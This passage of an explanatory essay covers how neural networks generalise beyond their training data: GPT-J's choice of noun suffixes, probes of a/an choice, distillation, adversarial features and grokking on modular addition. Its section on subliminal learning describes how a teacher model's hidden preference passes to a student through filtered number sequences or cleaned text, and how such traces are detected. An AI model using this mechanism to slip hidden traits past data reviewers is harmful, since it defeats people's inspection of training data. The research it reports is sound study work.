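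For comparison, they fitted two simpler models to the adjectives and nouns in the same text. The rule model finds sound patterns that predict the ending, rates each pattern's reliability, and applies the most reliable one that matches. The exemplar model stores all the words and predicts an ending from a new word's similarity to them, like the models of dot-pattern learning. Each had two versions, one counting every word once and the other counting every occurrence, so that common words had more influence. The table shows how often each version's predictions matched GPT-J's.

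| Ending | Rules, each word once | Rules, every occurrence | Exemplars, each word once | Exemplars, every occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -able | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| -ish | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| -ive | 65.8% | 66.2% | 62.2% | 68.8% |
| -ous | 65.7% | 61.3% | 61.0% | 70.3% |

The first two rows can't distinguish between the theories, because all four versions always predicted *-ity* for adjectives ending in *-able* and *-ness* for those ending in *-ish*. On the variable endings, all four made the same prediction for only 54% of the adjectives, and the exemplar model that counted every occurrence matched GPT-J's choices most often.

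The invented adjective "pepulative" shows why the models' predictions differ. The rule model predicts "pepulativity" because its most reliable matching rule is that adjectives in *-tive* take *-ity*. The exemplar model relies on similar words. Among nouns from adjectives in *-lative*, 88 end in *-ity* and 27 in *-ness*, and when each word counts once, this model also predicts "pepulativity". But "manipulative" is especially similar to "pepulative", and the training text contains "manipulativeness" 1,544 times and "manipulativity" only 26 times. When every occurrence counts, the frequency of "manipulativeness" changes the exemplar model's prediction to "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also favoured.

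This example supports a combination of similarity and frequency, but not exemplars without frequency, since that version made the same wrong prediction as the rules. Across the two variable endings, the exemplar model that counted each word once agreed with GPT-J least of the four models. For *-ive*, the better exemplar model led the better rule model by a margin small enough to be chance, but for *-ous* it was clearly ahead of both rule models. It still disagreed with GPT-J on about three adjectives in ten, so it may be only the best of the models compared.

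### Do regular words come from a rule?

GPT-J might still have used rules for regular endings and similarity for variable ones, much as Pinker and Prince proposed for people. Hofmann and colleagues tested this with real nouns, choosing adjectives for which only one of the two nouns appeared in the training text. They measured how much more probability GPT-J gave to that noun than to the missing one, and compared this difference for nouns that occurred up to ten times and nouns that occurred more than a hundred times.

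For all ten adjective endings in this test, including the most regular ones, GPT-J was more confident about nouns that occurred more often in its training data. If it produced nouns such as "selfishness" by rule, their frequency should not matter. The effect was larger for endings where *-ity* and *-ness* compete more. An exemplar model predicts this difference, because a word depends more on its own stored occurrences when similar words take different suffixes. Hofmann and colleagues concluded that GPT-J did not handle any of the endings by rule.

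That conclusion is too strong. The frequency test used words from the training text, and a model could have memorised "selfishness" while using a rule for "friquish". The test does count against the theory that regular words are never stored. It also shows that GPT-J stores the information an exemplar method would need, but not that GPT-J uses it for every new word.

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose nouns for the invented adjectives. The exemplar model that counted each word once agreed best with the speakers' majority choices, matching them on 76% of the *-ive* adjectives and 64% of the *-ous* ones. GPT-J matched them on 63% and 50%, and the newer GPT-4 on only 44% and 40%. On the regular endings, GPT-4 matched them at least 96% of the time, so a test with only regular words would have shown almost no difference between GPT-4 and people.

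They argue that people generalise from the number of different words that follow a pattern, while the language models depend too much on how often each word occurs. The evidence about GPT-4 is weaker because its training text is not public, so nobody could check that the words were new to it or fit the simpler models to the same text. The study covers only one pattern of word formation, and GPT-J is old and small by current standards.

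### Evidence for rule-like behaviour in newer models

A more recent experiment, on the choice between "a" and "an", found something closer to a rule. The choice depends on the next word's sound, not its spelling, so people say "an hour" and "a university". Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, studied it in small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, all trained on text without sound.

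A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. Kim and Lee trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property from these numbers, to tell words that take "a" from words that take "an". They trained it only on words whose spelling and sound agree, such as "banana" and "apple", and tested it on exceptions such as "hour" and "university". It was right on all 41 exceptions for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen and 49 of 50 for Gemma. A probe that had only learned to detect written vowels would have got every exception wrong.

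The probe found that a single direction, meaning one combination of the numbers, carries the information. When Kim and Lee removed that combination, a new probe could no longer tell the two groups apart. But a model might contain this information without using it, so they also tried an intervention, a deliberate change inside the model to see whether its output changes as predicted. They made 500 artificial words out of numbers that resembled those of real words, and varied only the position along this direction. They put each artificial word into a Chinese sentence, where nothing indicates "a" or "an", and had the models translate the sentence into English. As the position changed, all three models moved from favouring "a" to "an".

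The models had never seen these words, so they could not have memorised an article for each one. The result is good evidence that many words share one internal quantity that controls the choice of article. The test differs from Berko's because Kim and Lee set the relevant quantity themselves, whereas a child who hears "wug" has to work out what kind of word it is. They also labelled real words by the article that usually came before them in Wikipedia, so the quantity might represent "takes *an*" instead of "begins with a vowel sound". Changing the quantity had only a weak and inconsistent effect when they asked the models directly whether the artificial word began with a vowel sound.

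A model has to write "a" or "an" before the next word. Kim and Lee found that its internal activity at that point already encoded a prediction of the next word, and that changing the prediction along the direction that encoded it switched the article in up to 84–90% of cases. Invented words also produced the expected changes in Korean, Turkish, Italian and French models. Kim and Lee call the models' behaviour "rule-like" but say they do not claim to have found a symbolic rule.

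These findings are compatible with those about GPT-J. The next word's first sound almost always determines the choice between "a" and "an", while even very similar adjectives can differ in whether they take *-ity* or *-ness*. The two methods are also not sharply distinct. An exemplar model that ignores every property except the first sound will behave exactly like a rule if all the stored words with that kind of sound take the same article.

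Other tests with invented language give mixed results. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models descriptions of fictional languages whose rules go against common patterns in training text. The models tended to follow the descriptions and sometimes translated difficult passages exactly, which is hard to explain by familiar word patterns alone. But the descriptions stated the rules, so the models did not have to infer them from examples. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared networks with 107 Spanish speakers on invented verbs. The networks learned an irregular pattern from real verbs, but none extended it to the invented ones as people did. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) found that models did better on invented words in languages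 with more speakers. More text would help a model whether or not it learns rules, so this result doesn't show whether these models do.

### When the same score hides different methods

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch, which let them control exactly what the training data made possible. In each problem, the network sees an example of a pattern and has to complete a second sequence the same way. The problems use arbitrary symbols, but in ordinary words the example might be "dog cat dog" and the second sequence "sun pen ...". The answer is "sun", because the third word repeats the first. If the example is "dog cat cat", the answer is "pen".

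The abstract method is to check which earlier word the third one repeats. Li and Webb made a shortcut possible by letting some words appear only in the first role and others only in the second. If "dog" is always a first word, a network can copy the first word of the question whenever the example ends in "dog", without comparing words. When every word had a fixed role, the networks still scored close to 100% on held-out problems of the same kind.

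A test with the roles reversed separated the two methods. Given "cat dog cat" and "pen sun ...", the abstract method still gives the right answer, "pen". The shortcut treats "cat" as a second word and gives "sun". Networks trained with fixed roles and only 100 symbols failed this test, while networks trained with many more symbols passed.

Li and Webb also intervened on the network's internal activity. They took the average difference in activity between the two patterns and added it at the third word, to make the network treat one pattern as the other. This changed the answer to that of the opposite pattern 98% of the time in networks trained without fixed roles, but almost never in networks trained with fixed roles for every symbol. A greater variety of patterns in the training data also made the intervention work more often. With 100 symbols, it worked 5% of the time with two patterns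 and 95% of the time with ten.

Li and Webb studied small networks on an artificial task, which they designed to resemble one that Yang and colleagues had used in 2025 to study large language models. Yang and colleagues found components that turn particular words into abstract roles, work with the roles, and turn them back into words. Li and Webb's networks reproduced the first step but applied the pattern differently. Even networks without the special design of modern language models came to respond to the intervention, so the training data seems to matter more here than the design.

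The networks with only 50 or 100 symbols reached 95% accuracy while the intervention still had little or no effect. When Li and Webb continued training well beyond that point, the effect rose sharply. These networks were answering new problems correctly before they used the abstract pattern to do it.

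## Training data that omit or mislabel what is tested

Li and Webb designed every training problem, so they knew what their networks could learn from. Other researchers went further by removing what they planned to test from the training data, or by mislabelling the examples, and their models learned it anyway. But in all of these cases, another trained model helped to produce the data, so they may be weaker evidence than they seem that a model can know something that was not in its data.

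### Recognising a 3 without pictures of 3s

The oldest case comes from a method for reducing the computation needed to run neural networks. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small "student" network to match the outputs of a large "teacher" network that had already learned the task, which they called distillation.

The teacher's output for a handwritten digit is a list of ten probabilities, one for each possible answer. The right digit gets nearly all of the probability, but the way the rest is divided varies from picture to picture. Hinton and colleagues give the example of a 2 with one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while for another 2 the two probabilities are reversed. The teacher's outputs therefore record which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s, information that the label "2" leaves out.

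Probabilities this small would hardly affect the student's training, so Hinton and colleagues first make them larger. The network computes a score *z* for each digit and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

The temperature, *T*, is normally 1. At a temperature of 20, the ratio between two probabilities shrinks to its twentieth root. An answer that was a million times less probable than "2" becomes half as probable, and one that was a billion times less probable becomes about a third as probable. The student now has to match these ratios as well.

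The teacher made 67 errors on the 10,000 test digits. A smaller network made 146 when trained only on the labels, and 74 when also trained to match the teacher's softened outputs. Hinton and colleagues then removed every 3 from the student's training pictures. This student made 206 errors, including 133 on the 1,010 test 3s, so it got 87% of the 3s right. Most of its errors occurred because the bias for "3", a constant that the network adds to the score for "3" whatever the picture, was too low. When they raised the bias by 3.5, the student made 109 errors, 14 of them on 3s, so it got 98.6% of the 3s right even though its training pictures included none.

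To see how pictures of other digits could teach this, consider how the student computes its score for "3". It takes a weighted sum of its features and adds the bias:

$$z_3 = b_3 + \sum_k w_k\, f_k(x).$$

The teacher supplies a target for "3" with every training picture, whatever digit it shows. An 8 with a faint left side might get a fairly high target, and a plain vertical 1 a very low one. After thousands of such pictures, the student has learned how much each curve and stroke counts towards a 3, although no picture contained them all together. The bias for "3" probably came out too low because a low constant fits training data in which "3" is never the best answer.

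Hinton and colleagues chose the adjustment of 3.5 to get the best results on the test set, which makes the final score look slightly better than it should. But the adjustment can't have taught the student what a 3 looks like, because it multiplies the odds of "3" against every other digit by the same factor, about 33, for every picture. The student had already scored 87% before the adjustment.

They also trained a student only on pictures of 7s and 8s. It got 47.3% of the test digits wrong, but only 13.2% after they lowered the biases for "7" and "8" by 7.6. It had learned to recognise most examples of the ten digits from pictures of only two.

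The student's training set contained no 3s, but every picture in it came with a score for how much it resembled a 3. Those scores came from a teacher model that had trained on thousands of 3s. If the student had trained on the same pictures with ordinary labels, nothing in its training would have led it to answer "3".

### Wrong labels and invisible features

In the missing-3 experiment, anyone who looks at the teacher's outputs can find the numbers for "3", but in a later experiment the information was somewhere people can't see it.

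Changing a photograph too slightly for people to notice can make an image classifier give a confident wrong answer. Researchers call the altered photographs adversarial examples, and many had regarded them as a kind of malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the changes affect patterns that help to identify objects but that people don't perceive.

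They define a feature more broadly than usual, as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, whether or not a model uses it. Suppose there are two labels, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and *f* averages zero. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if it stays useful even after someone makes the most damaging change δ from a set of allowed small changes:

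$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

The shape of a dog's ears would be a robust feature. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust; a faint texture might be one.

To find out whether networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered each training photograph slightly so that an ordinary classifier gave it a chosen label, then relabelled the photograph to match. A photograph might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". They chose the new labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that all dogs became "cat", for example, and all cats became something else. They trained new classifiers on these photographs and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels. The photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of thing, on which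 guessing would score 10%, and Restricted ImageNet, a cut-down version of a collection of larger photographs.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered photographs, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered photographs, labels changed by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the best evidence. The new classifier was right far more often than chance, although no training photograph labelled "dog" looked like a dog. A classifier that relied on what people can see would have learned to label dogs "cat" and scored close to zero in the test. The training photographs labelled "dog" shared the alteration, so it must have something in common with ordinary photographs of dogs. Ilyas and colleagues concluded that standard image collections contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the label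 well, and that classifiers learn them.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, one of a set of replies published in the online journal *Distill*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also contained faint traces of visible features. Goh tested this by training a simple classifier that could use only ten robust features. With the random labels, it scored 23.5% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test, so at least that much of the success could have come from robust features. Goh compares this with a total of 88%, but that is the result for restricted ImageNet. The total for CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, so the share is larger than Goh's comparison suggests, although guessing alone would score 10%. With the fixed rule, Goh's classifier scored only 6.8%, worse than guessing, and Goh accepted that most of the success there plausibly came from non-robust features. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and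 colleagues, 2019), the original team replied that they had made the fixed-rule version to control for this leakage.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that a network can learn to classify images correctly from unaltered images that are all mislabelled. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 but stopped early, when it classified 63.1% of the test photographs correctly. It mislabelled 18,768 of the 50,000 training photographs. Wallace then trained a new network on only those photographs, with the first network's wrong labels, and it scored 49.7% on the ordinary test. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained on the clothing pictures and these labels recognised 91% of handwritten digits.

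Wallace explains the result as distillation. The labels come from a trained network, so they carry information about what that network learned, even when all of them are wrong. Engstrom and colleagues replied that this restated their own explanation. They suggest that the first network may associate green backgrounds with frogs and so label a horse in a field "frog". A second network trained on such mistakes learns the same association, which is a useful feature because it often holds in the ordinary photographs.

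Wallace also gives an example with no real pattern to learn. A small network learned random labels for 32 random points. Wallace then moved the points just far enough to make this network label them wrongly, and trained a second network on the moved points and the wrong labels. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points. Since those labels were random, it had recovered information only about the first network. But this test used points from the first network's training set. The CIFAR-10 test used photographs that neither classifier had trained on, where copying another network's boundaries would help only if they followed some real pattern.

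In a third reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) made alterations that fooled one classifier about 99% of the time but hardly ever fooled another classifier trained for the same task. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with standard alterations, new networks scored 23.7% or 33.2% on the ordinary test, depending on the measure used for the size of a change. Networks trained with the new alterations scored 2.5% and 2.8%. They had learned from the visible objects instead, and applied the rule's wrong labels to more than 70% of the test photographs.

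Nakkiran's labels agreed with a trained classifier just as the original ones did, but the new networks learned nothing useful from them about ordinary photographs. So agreement with a trained classifier isn't enough, and the alterations must also contain patterns that occur in real photographs of the labelled object. Engstrom and colleagues made this argument against the distillation explanation. They also said they had never meant to claim that every adversarial example depends on useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) includes both kinds and calls those that don't use features of the data "adversarial bugs".

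Nakkiran's objection to the definition of a feature is harder to answer. For every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that has the same value on all real data and differs only elsewhere. This is the same problem as Goodman's "grue", and it gives every collection of photographs non-robust features by definition. The case for invisible features therefore rests on the experiments, which show that networks learn some of them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that the experiments test these features on only one task, classifying labelled images. The features are real in the sense that they predict labels in new photographs from the same collection, but they may not help with anything else.

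### A preference carried by numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model acquired another model's preference for owls from training on lists of numbers. They called this subliminal learning.

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the usual design. The teacher is a language model with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every conversation, such as "You love owls." The researchers ask it to continue a sequence such as 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 with up to ten more numbers and nothing else. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers in the right format. The student is a copy of the model without the instruction. The researchers train it on the remaining number sequences and then ask it to name its favourite animal.

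Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, trained a model on numbers produced by a teacher biased towards cats. The model named the cat in 3.1% of its answers before training and 91.1% afterwards. Another copy of the model, trained on numbers from a teacher without the bias, named the cat in 2.9%. The two students differed only in which teacher had produced their numbers, so the biased teacher's numbers must contain something that the other teacher's numbers do not.

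The effect is sensitive to details of training. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. The "rank" of the correction limits how complicated it can be. They found the strongest effect at middling ranks, and none when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, with a system prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when tested with the same prompt, but in 13.0% with no system prompt and 0.9% with one that called it Qwen.

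Feng and colleagues found that the pattern across ranks came from the choice of learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. When they tuned it separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and weakened steadily as rank increased. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 correction named the cat 87% of the time, while a student that could change all its weights did so 3% of the time. More data strengthened the effect, as did penalties that keep the correction small. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also produced the effect in a small model while training all the weights, so it doesn't require LoRA, although LoRA makes it much easier to get.

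Feng and colleagues suggest that simple ways of fitting the numbers express the hidden preference more strongly than complicated ones. If so, whether a student model acquires the preference depends on its inductive bias as well as on the numbers. A student that is flexible enough can fit 25,800 sequences without coming to prefer cats.

### Does the student like cats?

Most of these experiments use teachers that love an animal, so they can't show whether the student learns the preference or only the topic. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, added teachers instructed to hate the animal. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-loving teachers named the cat in 42% of answers and students of cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. For cats, then, the students had mostly learned the topic rather than the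 teacher's attitude. The attitude mattered much more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it.

The change also affected how the students processed images. Amjith and colleagues trained the students on numbers alone, using a model that handles both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal activity for unrelated images moved towards the activity for images of the teacher's topic. When the researchers used a student whose teacher's topic was cats to interpret the prompts for an image generator, the generator drew more cats, even if the teacher had hated them.

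This is a good example of the problem with step 4 of the argument from generalisation. The hypothesis that the student has learned to love cats explains its answers about favourite animals. So does the hypothesis that cats come up more easily in anything the student produces, which also fits the results with cat-hating teachers.

### Why the student needs a similar starting point

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with unrelated starting points, and their explanation of the effect depends on a shared start. For example, a model might have one adjustable number, *w*, which starts at 1. The next number it outputs is 5*w*, and its score for owls is 2*w*. Training the teacher to like owls moves *w* to 1.2, which raises its owl score from 2 to 2.4 and, as a side effect, changes its output from 5 to 6. The student also starts with *w* = 1 and trains only to output the 6. It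 can do this only by moving *w* to 1.2, so its owl score rises to 2.4 too.

A different model also produces 5*w* as its next number but has an owl score of 3 − *w*. It starts with the same outputs, 5 and 2. Learning to produce the 6 lowers its owl score to 1.8, whereas the same training data raised the first model's score.

A real model has far more weights and can match the teacher in many ways, but a similar result holds for the first small step. Let *d* be the change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let *J* describe how the outputs that the student copies respond to small changes in the weights. The student begins where the teacher began, so its outputs differ from the teacher's by about *Jd*. A small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

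$$d\cdot\left(\eta\,J^{\top}J\,d\right)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^{2}\ge 0.$$

The overlap can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's change, whatever inputs it trains on. If the teacher's change was one small step that reduced its error on some task, the student's step also reduces that error or leaves it about the same. If the two models start from different weights, the difference between them isn't *d*, and the guarantee no longer holds.

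A version of the experiment with handwritten digits tests this directly. Both networks have ten outputs for the digits and a few extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits with the ten outputs. The student then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs, and only on pictures of random noise. It gets even less information than the student without 3s, since it sees no digits and no scores for digits. In Li and colleagues' version, a student with the same starting weights as the teacher still recognised 75.2% of real digits, while a student with different starting weights recognised 9.5%, about what guessing would give.

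The guarantee covers only one step of training. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, measured the overlap throughout training in a similar experiment, where students averaged 55.3% on real digits. The overlap was very small but positive on 78% of the steps. When they removed the part of each step that would have helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. The small overlap was therefore responsible for nearly everything the students had learned about digits.

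The requirement that teacher and student share a starting point is less strict in language models. Tang and colleagues compared thousands of students in Pythia, a family of small models. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of the students ended with a higher probability for the teacher's animal than any student in the comparison group, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had been trained on their original data in a different order, 19% of students passed the same test, with a median rise of 0.8 points. Some transfer also occurred between models of different sizes and designs. Students from the teacher's own model had no consistent advantage when they were instead trained to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names,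 which give the student a much more direct source for the teacher's preference.

Researchers disagree about what happens inside the models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found that the teacher's instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to its internal activity, and that training gives the student a similar vector. Undoing that part of the change in the student removed more than half of the preference. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, studied other models and found such a match only when they had added the vector to the teacher themselves, not when the teacher had received an instruction.

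### Where the trace is

The student might be picking up on meaningful associations in the numbers. For example, a cat-loving model might write more 9s because people say that cats have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights before making the teacher and the student from it. If the numbers depended on such associations, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that the link between cats and numbers is mostly an accident of the particular model's weights, although Hadley and Gultepe don't claim that noise is the only cause.

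The trace is still a physical property of the data, and in some cases a simple one. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. In the small Pythia models, the new sequences produced 40% to 92% of the original effect. In the OLMo models they produced only 5% to 36%, so most of the trace there must lie in something other than these frequencies, such as the order of the numbers or their relation to the question.

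The trace of a teacher's preference can be easier to detect when the teacher writes ordinary text. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers everyday questions, and filters remove every answer that refers to its favourite subject. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the preference can pass between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) showed that a program can often identify the favourite subject without training a student. The program converts the filtered answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracts those for clean answers, and looks for the closest topic. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 when they knew which model had been the teacher and 0.46 when they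 didn't.

A trained model had put the tested feature into each of these training sets, where it was implied but not stated, so a person who read through the data would wrongly conclude that it was missing. How much the data imply also depends on the model trained on them. Networks of several different designs learned from the altered photographs, but a model learns little about the preference for cats from the number sequences unless its weights closely resemble the teacher's. The numbers imply that preference only in combination with the student's starting weights, so a search of the numbers alone could easily miss it.

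## A small network that learns modular addition

It is hard to tell what training data contain when another trained model has helped to make them. Arithmetic avoids this problem because researchers can write out every possible sum and choose which ones to train on. They can also use a network small enough to analyse in detail. In one well-known case, they did this and found a feature that is not given explicitly in any training example.

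The network learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Mathematicians write this as 10 + 4 = 2 (mod 12) and call 12 the modulus. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then return to 0, so 100 + 20 = 7.

### Success long after memorisation

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to fill the gaps in tables of operations like this one. Each number was a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing about the symbol for 5 showed that it comes before 6 or is half of 10.

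In Power and colleagues' most dramatic example, the network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of the training entries right within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of getting the other entries right until step 100,000, and it took close to a million steps to learn them. They called this late success "grokking".

Networks trained on less data took longer to generalise. When the training set held between 25% and 30% of a table of permutations, removing another 1% of the data raised the typical training time by 40% to 50%. Networks trained with weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights towards zero, needed less than half as much data as networks trained with most other changes to the method. On some tables, the networks never generalised in the time allowed. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, they memorised the training entries but did not generalise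 even with 95% of the table.

When Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition, the numbers lay roughly on a circle. The plot did not show whether the network used the circle to add.

### How the network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They used a random 30% of the 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers, about 3,830 sums, for training and tested the network on the rest. It soon fitted the training sums, and after about 10,000 passes through them its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%.

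The network begins by giving each number a position on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the number *a* sits at the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113, and the network represents this position by the cosine and sine of the angle. With *k* = 1, the numbers would follow each other round the circle in order. With *k* = 14, each number is 14 places on from the one before. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

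It then combines the positions of the two numbers, using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The results are the cosine and sine of the sum's own position. To read off the answer, the network gives every candidate *c* a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

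On each circle, a candidate answer *c* scores 1 if it is right and less than 1 otherwise. The network then adds up each candidate's scores from the five circles, giving some circles more weight than others.

You can work out 10 + 4 on a 12-hour clock by hand, using just one circle with 30 degrees between neighbouring numbers.

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300° | 0.5 | −0.866 |
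| 4 | 120° | −0.5 | 0.866 |

The cosine of the sum is 0.5 × (−0.5) − (−0.866) × 0.866, which is −0.25 + 0.75, or 0.5. The sine is (−0.866) × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.866, or 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The candidate 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and the candidate on the opposite side of the clock, 8, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a little noise could change the result. Several circles make the method more reliable, because numbers that are close together on one are usually far apart on another. If the network's five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

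### Removing the circles

Waves in a network's weights might be a by-product that plays no part in computing its answers, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened on the network. They measured performance by the loss, which is zero when the network gives every right answer a probability of 1 and about 4.7 when it gives all 113 possible answers equal probability. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024.

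When they removed any one of the five key frequencies from the output, the loss rose sharply. Removing any other frequency did not raise the loss, and removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They ran similar tests one stage earlier, on the activity of the network's neurons, where ten directions carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies. Keeping only those directions halved the loss, while removing them raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

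This is stronger evidence than the network's correct answers, because a method that did not depend on these circles would still have worked after they were removed. It also shows that the circles were nearly all the network needed.

Nanda and colleagues then applied similar tests to earlier stages of training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums without using the key frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on them increasingly, although its loss on the held-out sums stayed flat. It then suddenly succeeded on new sums as weight decay removed the memorised answers. The network had therefore been developing a general feature for thousands of passes while still failing on the held-out sums, so that failure did not show that it had learned nothing general.

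### What the training sums implied

No held-out pair was in the training set in the same order, but because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*, about 30% of the held-out sums of two different numbers appeared there in reverse order. A network that memorised its training sums and ignored the order of the numbers could answer those, but would have no way to answer the other 70%.

The circle does not appear in the training examples, each of which consists only of three symbols. To see how the examples could imply it, suppose that every symbol has a place on a circle of 113 places, and that adding two symbols means adding their places. Each training sum is then an equation, and about 3,830 equations are almost certainly enough to fix the places of all 113 symbols, except for the step between consecutive numbers. That step can be 1 place, or 14, or 35, and every sum still works. If mirror images count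 as the same, there are 56 such arrangements, and the network used five of them. All 56 fit the full addition table equally well, just as the map and its mirror image both fit the distances between towns. The choice of five must therefore have come from something else, such as the random starting weights or the particular sums in the training set.

This argument began by assuming a circle, but a learner can fit the training sums without one. The network did so after 1,400 passes, and only later, after 14,000, did it fit them using circles. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, because the circular method fits the sums with smaller weights. Their networks never generalised without weight decay or some other restraint, although the division network of Power and colleagues generalised without weight decay after close to a million steps. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*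 (2026) reports that networks generalise sooner when their design leaves less room for memorising and favours circular solutions. So a learner needs a suitable inductive bias to get from the sums to the circle.

The symbols also don't show whether a network's task is addition or multiplication. Power and colleagues point out that multiplying non-zero numbers modulo 97 gives the same table as adding modulo 96, with the symbols renamed. A smaller example is addition modulo 4 and multiplication modulo 5. If we rename 0, 1, 2 and 3 as 1, 2, 4 and 3, the sum 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 2 × 4 = 3, which is true modulo 5, and every other entry works too. A network that has learned one table has therefore learned the other. When researchers say that it has learned to "add", they are using information about the symbols that the network does not have.

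### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks could get every sum right in different ways. They compared two transformers that added numbers modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets a transformer vary how much each symbol contributes to a result and allows it to multiply quantities. In the other, they fixed every symbol's contribution in advance. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the ordinary network added the angles, as in Nanda and colleagues' account, a method they called the Clock. The other network averaged the two numbers' positions, which they called the Pizza.

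On a 12-hour clock, the pairs that add up to 2 include 8 and 6, and 11 and 3. The midpoint of 8 and 6 lies towards 7, and the midpoint of 11 and 3 lies towards 1. The midpoints of all such pairs lie on the line from 1 to 7. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line the midpoint is on. This method fails for 10 and 4, the sum worked out above, because those numbers are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre of the clock, where all the lines cross.

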